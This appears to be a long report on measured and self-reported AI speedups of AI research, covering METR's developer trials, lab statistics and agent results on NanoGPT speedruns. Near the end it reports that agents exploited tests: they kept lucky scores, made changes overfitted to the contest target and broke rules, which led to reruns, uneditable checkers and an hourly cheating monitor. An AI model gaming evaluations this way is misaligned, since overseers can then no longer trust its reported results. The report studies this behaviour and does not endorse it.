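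People who expected fast progress in AI coding have been more accurate so far, and lab staff were more likely to expect it. This is a reason to take lab staff's forecasts seriously, but it is weaker evidence about their forecasts for research ideas, which are harder to check automatically than whether code runs. Lab researchers also see new models early, but that tells them little about what will happen once AI does all the research, since nobody has seen that yet.

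The samples probably lean toward people who take the question seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through referrals and professional contacts. Forethought says its five interviewees best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress over the next decade.

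The vague definition of automated AI research is a bigger problem. Field and colleagues told participants that it meant AI able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which coding agents already do. The term they used originally meant AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. Twenty of the 25 participants called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they may have meant different things by it. Later, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a public statement warning that the companies "could be close to automating AI research," which people can also read in many ways.

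Participants also heard a definition of an intelligence explosion in which each generation of AI arrives faster than the last, "resulting in exponential growth". But exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, which in the Jones model means r is exactly 1. Participants who expected a constant growth rate and those who expected a rising one could therefore both have answered yes.

Questions about particular tasks avoid some of this confusion. Five of Owen's eight interviewees would have preferred tests of partial automation to tests that require AI to finish a whole task alone.

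## What did randomized trials find about developers who use AI?

In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to do their work when they could use AI, yet afterwards they thought AI had cut their time by 20%. METR repeated the trial with newer tools later that year and saw signs of a speedup. But by then so many developers avoided working without AI that METR no longer trusted the method.

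### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

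Each developer listed real work, such as bugs to fix and features to add, in tasks of about two hours or less. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether to allow AI on it. When METR allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes another developer requested in review.

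Earlier field studies counted lines of code or pull requests, which are batches of changes that a developer submits for review. AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or by splitting the same work into more batches. METR avoided this by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. Those tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. (The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own predictions, and the estimate corrects for that.)

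Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take long, both with AI and without it, but they misjudged how much AI would help.

The trial had only 16 developers and its interval nearly reaches zero, so it is weak evidence that AI slowed down experienced programmers in general. It is much stronger evidence that these developers did not get the large time savings they and the experts expected.

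### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The first is overconfidence. Developers could have stopped using AI if they had noticed that it was slowing them down, but they thought it was helping.

The developers also knew their projects very well, so AI had less to add. The slowdown was larger on kinds of task a developer had done before. One developer who was new to a feature of the version-control system Git thought AI had saved three hours. Another doubted that an agent could ever beat the maintainer of a very specialized part of the code.

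The other three explanations are about AI's weaknesses. The developers found that AI did worse in large, complicated projects and lacked knowledge nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that older data would still work. It was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and three quarters of the developers read every line of code AI wrote. Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers, and were idle somewhat more.

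The evidence was unclear on ten possible explanations for the slowdown. For example, developers may have done more than the task required when they had AI, since they wrote 47% more code per hour of predicted work. But those who said their tasks had grown in this way were slowed down less than the others, and we would expect the opposite if the extra work caused the slowdown. Some developers said AI made the work less tiring, so they may have accepted a slower pace in return.

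Becker and colleagues found evidence against the remaining six explanations, including cheating, an unfamiliar editor and outdated models. They warn that the trial was too small to test any single explanation properly.

### The follow-up

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported on a second trial, which METR started in August 2025. Over the year, more developers had begun using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole coding task from a description. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied data on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

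| Group | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. The small gain among new developers is also surprising, because some of them worked on smaller, newer projects, where AI should help more if METR's explanations for the first result are right.

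METR considers the data unreliable mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from them. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and the lower pay probably discouraged others. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Some developers also submitted tasks but never finished them if METR then ruled out AI.

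Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't change the rest. AI then saves 25% of the developer's time. But if the developer keeps four of those five tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only about 8%.

Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some had difficulty working out how many hours to report.

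METR thinks its figures are probably lower bounds on these developers' speedup, and that AI helped them more in early 2026 than a year earlier. METR (2026) went further in a progress report, writing that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. The trial alone hardly supports that claim. METR bases its belief that the speedup grew partly on conversations with participants, and it calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the change.

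*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the published data to check whether AI helped with some tasks more than others. AI cut task time by about 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained the most saved an estimated 25%.

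TFD, a pseudonymous blogger, then roughly adjusted for the missing data by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were absent and that they resembled the biggest gainers in the sample. This raised the overall time saving to about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favor a large speedup and does not present the result as a best guess. The true saving could still be higher, because developers kept out of the trial the sort of task that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2, a saving of 90%.

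### How much extra code becomes finished software?

Before METR's trials, the largest randomized study of AI coding tools covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. It found that the tools raised output, measured in pull requests, by 26%. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that junior developers got most of the gain, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing measurable. This fits METR's first result, although this study tested older tools.

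In a controlled study of regular copilot users, *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared a coding agent with a copilot, a tool that suggests code or answers questions while a person does the work. The agent reduced users' effort and could complete tasks they might not have managed themselves, but it was harder to make sure they understood what it was doing. If someone has to approve every change to a project, working out what the agent did could use up much of the time saved.

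The best recent evidence from ordinary companies suggests that it does. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied records of engineers' work at 718 companies from 2021 to March 2026. It compared changes at companies that had adopted AI with changes over the same period at companies that adopted it later or not at all. Because AI was not assigned at random, the comparison is valid only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without it.

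After companies adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of completed tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%. They found no sign that the tasks had become larger. Reviews took longer, involved more comments and sent more code back for revision. (These figures are averages for whole companies, including engineers who rarely used agents, so heavy users may have gained more.)

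MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar result from Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. Developers who used AI increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but they produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases than developers who didn't use it. App stores also received more releases, without a matching rise in downloads or reviews.

Amdahl's law predicts this pattern if AI speeds up writing code and people still review it, and slower reviews make the bottleneck worse.

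Such studies are hard to combine into one estimate. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research and counted 187 different measures of productivity. A typical study used about five of them. They conclude that AI can help developers, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

### Felt and measured speedup

People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work have risen much faster than the measured speedups. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR phrased the question.

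METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their impressions, possibly too much. METR also examined seven people who had given at least two estimates of tenfold or more. Only two had public work that METR could check, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

The first trial is the only study METR knows of that measured both felt and actual speedup for the same people in the same units. It found a gap of about 40 percentage points, but there is no obvious way to use that gap to correct later self-reports. A developer who reports working three times as fast is claiming to take 67% less time. Subtracting 40 points leaves a saving of 27%, or a speedup of about 1.4 times. The error can also be treated as a ratio. Developers in the trial thought tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, but the tasks actually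 took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. Dividing 3 by 1.5 gives a speedup of 2 times. The trial can't show which correction is better, or whether people who have since spent a year working with agents still make the same mistake. Self-reported speedups at AI companies raise the same problem.

### Trials in which everyone uses AI

METR considered several new designs after the second trial, such as paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but recruiting developers would be even harder.

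METR (2026) tried to estimate time savings without a trial, using transcripts of people's sessions with coding agents. The method divides the time a task would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on it. To measure the time spent, it counts each ten-minute period in which the person typed a message, and counts it only once if several agents were running. METR researcher Amy Deng applied the method to 5,305 transcripts from colleagues. The result is meant as an upper bound, presumably because people give agents the work that agents do best.

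METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (late November 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had access to AI. They each had eight working hours to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

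Participants in the pilot could not hold back tasks, and the work was much closer to AI research than fixing bugs in a web library is. But the pilot measured only the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, not how much Opus 4.6 had already sped people up. If Opus 4.6 had made people twice as fast at this task as they were without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast. The pilot also used a single task with an easily measured result, which is the kind of work where AI tends to do best.

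### From developers' tasks to a frontier lab

Like the developers in METR's first trial, engineers at frontier labs maintain large codebases that they know well, so the trial may be a fair guide to some of their work. Researchers, however, often write short new programs for a single experiment, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects and unfamiliar code. The tools differ even more than the setting, since the models in the trial are now well over a year old and lab staff can use new ones before the public does.

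Time per task is also an imperfect measure of how much useful work people do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes documents and pull requests. A document takes an hour with or without AI, but AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, so the engineer starts writing more of them. AI makes the engineer 1.7 times as fast at the old mix of tasks and 3 times as fast at the new mix. Under METR's assumptions, the value of a day's work rises by a factor of 2.2. METR thinks the tasks in its trials were probably between the old mix and the new one, so the trials could overstate or understate the gain in value.

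The trials also left out design discussions, reviewing other people's code, choosing experiments and waiting for chips. The 18% time saving among returning developers is a coding uplift of about 1.2, which would raise researchers' output by only about 10% under Kwa's square-root assumption. METR thinks the true uplift is probably higher, so this figure is more useful to forecasters as a lower bound than as an estimate of AI's current effect on a lab.

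## What do AI companies report about their own speedup?

OpenAI and Anthropic have reported very large increases in code, agent use and successful AI work. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. The companies have publicly claimed much smaller increases in the overall pace of research.

### Code written by AI

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, AI wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80%. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code.

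These shares are a poor measure of speed, since an engineer might spend as long describing and checking AI's code as they would have spent typing it themselves. The amount of code per person is a better measure. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier flat level.

The two figures seem hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote 80% of eight times as much code, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times everything an engineer used to merge, even though engineers now mostly direct and review. This is partly because Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's code, and because the remainder includes files that other software generated.

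Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". One reason is that AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. Kwa looked at ten developers in METR's 2025 trial who completed tasks both with and without AI. They wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold figure by these two numbers gives a rise of 3.1 to 6.6 times.

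Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, and then more than tripled in six months. For wordiness to explain that jump, AI's code would have had to become far wordier in those six months, and Kwa has seen little sign of this.

It is harder to adjust for code that works but isn't worth much. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would have done without AI. The fixes were presumably useful, but Anthropic had never thought them worth four years of an engineer's time, so counting them as four years of progress would overstate their value.

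Anthropic says that human review of new code has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude check every proposed change as well. Anthropic tested this on past changes and found that Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website.

### Staff estimates

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, whom it reached through internal channels and direct requests. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, they said they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise.

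Anthropic ran further surveys when it had new models to assess:

| Date | Who answered | Estimated productivity compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5× |
| November 2025 | Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2×, mean above 3× |
| February 2026 | 16 users of Claude Opus 4.6 | Median 2×, mean 2.5×, range 1.3× to 8× |
| March 2026 | 130 members of research teams, about Claude Mythos Preview | Median about 4× |

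The rise is partly due to better models, but the surveys also asked different people, which matters when extrapolating the trend. Uplift rose from 1.5× in August to 4× in March, so the amount above 1× grew sixfold, from 0.5 to 3, doubling about every 2.7 months. The AI Futures Project started from 1.25× instead and got a doubling time of about two months.

In May 2026, METR criticized a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions like these.

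METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

The March survey had far more respondents, but a larger sample doesn't help if everyone overestimates. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat below 4×, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and partly because METR found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

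The meaning of the 4× was also somewhat unclear. When Anthropic first published it in April, Ryan Greenblatt responded in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The figure could have meant a labor uplift of 4, or only that employees would take four times as long to do their current tasks without AI, which is a much weaker claim. Anthropic later said it had asked about output on the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which is closer to a labor uplift.

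Greenblatt's own guess was about 1.55×, or 1.75× for engineering alone, based partly on conversations with Anthropic employees. If the 4× figure were accurate, it would have moved Greenblatt's median date for an Automated Coder from four years away to about 1.3 years away. So the survey result is a reason to expect full coding automation in 2027 if taken literally, but otherwise only a minor update.

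### What researchers would give up to keep AI

OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's resources they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. The median answers were 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

If a team with agents and 60% of its people gets as much done as a full team without agents, then agents are worth about as much as having 1.67 times as many people. The two answers together also give a rough figure for research speed. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, losing 30% of compute cuts research output as much as losing 40% of labor if compute has a weight of about 0.59. Either loss then cuts output by about 19%, so agents would have to make the team's research about 1.23 times as fast to make up for it.

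This is far below 4×, partly because the numbers measure different things. People may find it easier to imagine losing colleagues or chips than a year of work without AI, so this question could produce more careful answers. But it is still hypothetical, and the result depends on whether the researchers imagined using older AI or no AI.

### The overall pace of research

Anthropic's leaders have also given much lower figures for the company as a whole. In a February 2026 podcast interview, chief executive Dario Amodei put the total speedup from coding models at perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. That same month, the 16 users of Opus 4.6 reported an average of 2.5×. Both figures could be right if writing code was only one of the things slowing research.

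In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety and capability report released with the model in April, Anthropic puts the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling of overall progress. It attributes most of the gain to engineering rather than research judgment. Anthropic estimated that staff uplift would have to be about ten times higher for the overall pace to double.

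If the observed uplift was 4×, doubling the pace would take about 40×. Greenblatt found this very hard to believe and guessed that about 5× would be enough, while the AI Futures Project's model implied about 8×. Perhaps Anthropic didn't take its 4× literally and was allowing for that. But if it believed the 40×, it was relying on a much more reassuring model of AI research than any outsiders had published. Greenblatt asked it to publish that model or let someone review it.

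The gap had narrowed by August, when Anthropic described the speedup from AI as substantial, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

Google DeepMind has published less about its staff. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research, and found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. This is compatible with large speedups on individual tasks. Google may also be behind the other two in using agents.

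### How much the agents work

OpenAI's figures are more about how much its employees use AI. OpenAI reported in a study of its own staff that by June 2026, the median user in its research department was generating 56 times as much AI output as in November 2025, a larger increase than in any other department.

In September, OpenAI added that its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as one workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

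*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output for each human day. But OpenAI measured how long agents ran, not what they produced. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed idea still adds a full workday. If a new model did the same work in half the time, the figure would fall.

Spending has the same weakness. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. EconoTimes reports that these figures had risen to $2,400 and $23,000 by October. OpenAI says some of the increase may come from switching to more expensive models and from changes in how the models and the software around them behave.

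At $2,400 a day, a researcher would use about $600,000 of AI at list prices in a year of 250 working days. A company probably wouldn't allow this if it thought the agents were useless. But OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and the researchers pay nothing, so the $600,000 doesn't measure what the agents are worth. Use at the 90th percentile is also ten times the median, so a company-wide average, like Anthropic's eightfold rise in code, could depend heavily on a small number of people.

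The number of experiments per researcher is closer to what we care about. In August 2026 it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, and it had risen along with the use of coding agents. But OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown a lot, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. The measure also counts a tiny test the same as a large training run.

Some of the more convincing evidence is that researchers at OpenAI have been asking one another for less technical help, a side effect nobody was aiming for. Posts in one of the main support channels have declined, with no matching rise in other channels OpenAI knows of, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. This suggests that agents solve many infrastructure problems, but it can't show how much they speed up research.

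### How often the agents succeed

Both companies also look at whether agents finish the work researchers give them. For its September report, OpenAI took a random 2% of conversations from January to July and had an AI classifier estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose, but more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

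OpenAI revised the method for its November report, which counts only tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did far better at some kinds of work than others. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. (The other 75% were not necessarily failures, since a person may have stepped in and finished the job with the agent.)

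OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could change the average success rate even if the agents did not improve. If 30% of tasks were monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and 70% were serving code, with a 25% success rate, the average would be 41%. If the shares were reversed, it would be 63%. OpenAI did see a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring during 2026. The bias could also go the other way, because people who trust their agents more will give them harder problems.

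Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In one task, an upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another until it found the cause. This took about two hours, and would normally have taken two or three days.

We can't compare the 76% with OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic sorted tasks by how open-ended they were rather than by length. Its judge was Claude, which counted a session as a success if the agent had clearly done the task without needing corrections. A judge built from the same kind of model may miss the mistakes the agent missed. The measure also depends on people noticing errors. If engineers check Claude's work less carefully because they have come to trust it, they will make fewer corrections and the success rate will rise.

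In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September, which is 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate from Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam concludes that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice because their designers choose tasks that a computer can score.

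That is probably true, but an 80% standard is very sensitive to bad tasks. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks may have been impossible. If 15% of tasks fail because the request was impossible or the researcher changed their mind partway through, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80%. The benchmark has few such tasks. The internal data are better evidence of how much help researchers get than of the hardest task AI can do.

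### The automated research intern

In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's definition gives no success rate and allows for human direction, so it is a fairly easy standard to meet. In October, agents finished only about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and tasks lasting several days are presumably harder. The announcement therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI can hand over a few days of research and expect a finished result, though an intern who needs frequent correction can still be useful.

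### Choosing what to work on

OpenAI also used Epoch AI's taxonomy to sort the tokens (pieces of text) that its coding agents produced. Every category grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category at the start of the year. Technical help and monitoring then grew notably, while high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total.

This fits the expectation that deciding what to work on is the task people will keep longest. But tokens are a poor measure of planning, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. Researchers may also discuss plans with a chatbot, and those conversations would not appear in data on coding agents.

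Anthropic tested a smaller kind of judgment, choosing the next step in a research session. It collected 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

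The 64% figure doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than a researcher, because Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly. On 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the model would win about 42% of the time overall. The improvement over five months is more meaningful than the 64% figure, though with 129 cases the rise of 13 percentage points could be partly chance.

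### Reasons to report high or low numbers

Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its June figures while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Investors care whether its products make people more productive. However, the same post also argued for having the option to pause AI development, an argument companies don't usually make to attract investors. OpenAI reused its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay about how better AI makes more work worth paying for.

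Companies have a reason to prefer low numbers in safety reports. Anthropic treats a doubling of its overall pace of progress as a threshold for concern, so an estimate just under 2x is convenient. Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by July, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). None of this shows that either company misreported anything, but a company can choose among many defensible measures of speedup and use a different one for each audience.

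Outsiders could check companies' reported speedups more easily if companies published the same measures on a regular schedule. OpenAI has proposed that every lab do so, and thinks governments should require it. Naam argues that Anthropic has fallen behind OpenAI and Google in releasing detailed data on real tasks. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for an outside assessment in the autumn, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

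## How much has AI already improved the training of AI?

In 2025, AI found a way to cut the training time of a frontier model by 1%. Most of the public evidence from 2026 comes from much smaller models, about the size of GPT-2, on which AI agents have made gains of 1% to 17%.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that improves programs by trial and selection. An engineer supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores it. Gemini models then write modified versions, with a fast model producing many ideas and a stronger one producing better ones. The system runs and scores every version, stores the results in a database, and puts some of the best programs into the next prompt. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which reports results from applying the system to mathematical problems, compares this process to natural selection,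 with the language model supplying the mutations.

Most of the proposals can be bad, because the test filters them out. But the method only works on problems that a computer can score.

One of those problems was to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out a single operation on a chip. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into pieces, which made an important Gemini kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, by up to 32.5%, but Google DeepMind doesn't report how much this affected total training time.

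AlphaEvolve's other large gain was in assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. As VentureBeat explains, a machine can run out of memory while its processors still have room for more work. AlphaEvolve wrote a simple rule that reduces this waste and recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. That is a lot of chips, but a one-time increase.

Customers have reported larger gains. According to Google Cloud, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of its models. Klarna's code probably had much more room for improvement than Gemini's, which specialists had already spent years optimizing.

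### Tuning a small model overnight

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, let a coding agent experiment for two days with the training of a small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which took 11% less time to train. *Auto-research* (adlrocha) reports that the time needed to reach the quality of GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

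One of the agent's improvements was to add regularization, a standard way of keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely, to a part of the model that lacked it. The people who had maintained the code for months had missed this. But the agent's 11% improvement came after people had already cut the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 roughly 900-fold, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $48, partly by using better chips.

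Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods for automatically searching for better model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker, because an agent can write any code and learn from its earlier experiments.

Kahn points out that the agent was improving a much smaller model, not itself. For the research loop, it matters more whether the improvements work at scale, because a lab could then use them to train the agent's successor. Karpathy expects labs to have many agents tune small models and then test the most promising ideas on larger ones. His code was 630 lines long, and a frontier lab's is orders of magnitude longer.

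### Agents against human speed records

The NanoGPT speedrun, which METR used to estimate the returns to human labor, also shows how agents compare with people. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, over 77 records. METR found that four of those records credited an AI agent alongside a person. Two of the four improved kernels. In another, an agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

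METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, but many recent human records were no deeper. It also couldn't tell how much the human partners had steered the agents, or how many failed attempts came before each success.

Agents had been much worse at this a year earlier. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code for one record and asked them to match the next. The agents, running models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, struggled even when given a detailed description of what the human contributor had changed.

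The company Prime Intellect has run the largest public tests, using a version of the contest in which competitors may change only the optimizer and related settings. They try to reach a fixed level of quality in as few training steps as possible. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents carried out about 10,000 runs over two weeks in May. The better agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, got this down to 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

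That agent relied heavily on ideas from the human entries, which it could read online. When Prime Intellect told the agents to use only new ideas, they did not improve on the baseline. People also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it from breaking the rules.

In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models without internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record had by then fallen to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. None of the models invented a fundamentally new method. They mostly found the same ideas, and the best models did better by testing those ideas more carefully. They repeated borderline experiments, went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removed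 changes that no longer helped.

The results of the main tests are:

| Test | Human baseline | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest steps, with internet (May 2026) | 2,990 | 2,930 (Opus 4.7) |
| Fewest steps, without internet (August 2026) | 2,600 | 2,726 (Fable 5) |
| Shortest training time, METR (July 2026) | About $2,500 of labor per 1% gain | About 1.5% for up to $10,000 (Opus 4.8) |
| NanoGPT-Bench, by the company Intology | Five months of progress | Less than 10% of it in 2.7 days |

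This version of the contest doesn't limit how long a step can take, so an optimizer that does more calculation per step can score better by needing fewer steps, even if it doesn't save any time.

AI companies use smaller tests of this kind to track what their models can do. Prime Intellect notes that Anthropic has agents optimize a model on a machine without AI chips, while OpenAI gives agents less than a day on the NanoGPT speedrun with a single chip. A high score shows that a model can optimize training code, but not that the company's own training has become cheaper.

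### Speedups that disappeared

For its July test, METR started six models from a speedrun record set in March, when training took about 86 seconds. Each model had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. All six appeared to speed up training, but when METR reran their versions at least 40 times each, those from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed no gain.

These two models had been picking versions that scored well by luck. Results vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of equally good versions and keeps the best score will seem to improve steadily.

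Two newer models made real gains, about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer to review their changes. Some exploited the test. For example, one of GPT-5.5's changes stopped updating a large part of the model being trained once its score was very close to the target. This saves time in the contest but is too closely fitted to that target to be useful elsewhere. The maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer thought the best idea was a faster way of loading data, but most of the changes were "fiddling with knobs".

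METR measures an agent's skill by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and the agent would make equal progress. Below that budget, the agent makes more progress than people would. Opus 4.8's horizon was about $3,300, assuming people need $2,500 to gain 1%. If they need only $1,000, the horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. METR also thinks its setup encouraged agents to waste money on experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

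Prime Intellect had seen agents exploit its statistical test in earlier runs, so in August it required them to run the training for each claimed record eight times from fixed random starting points. A program the agents couldn't edit checked the results. A separate AI looked for cheating every hour and found none in hundreds of reports.
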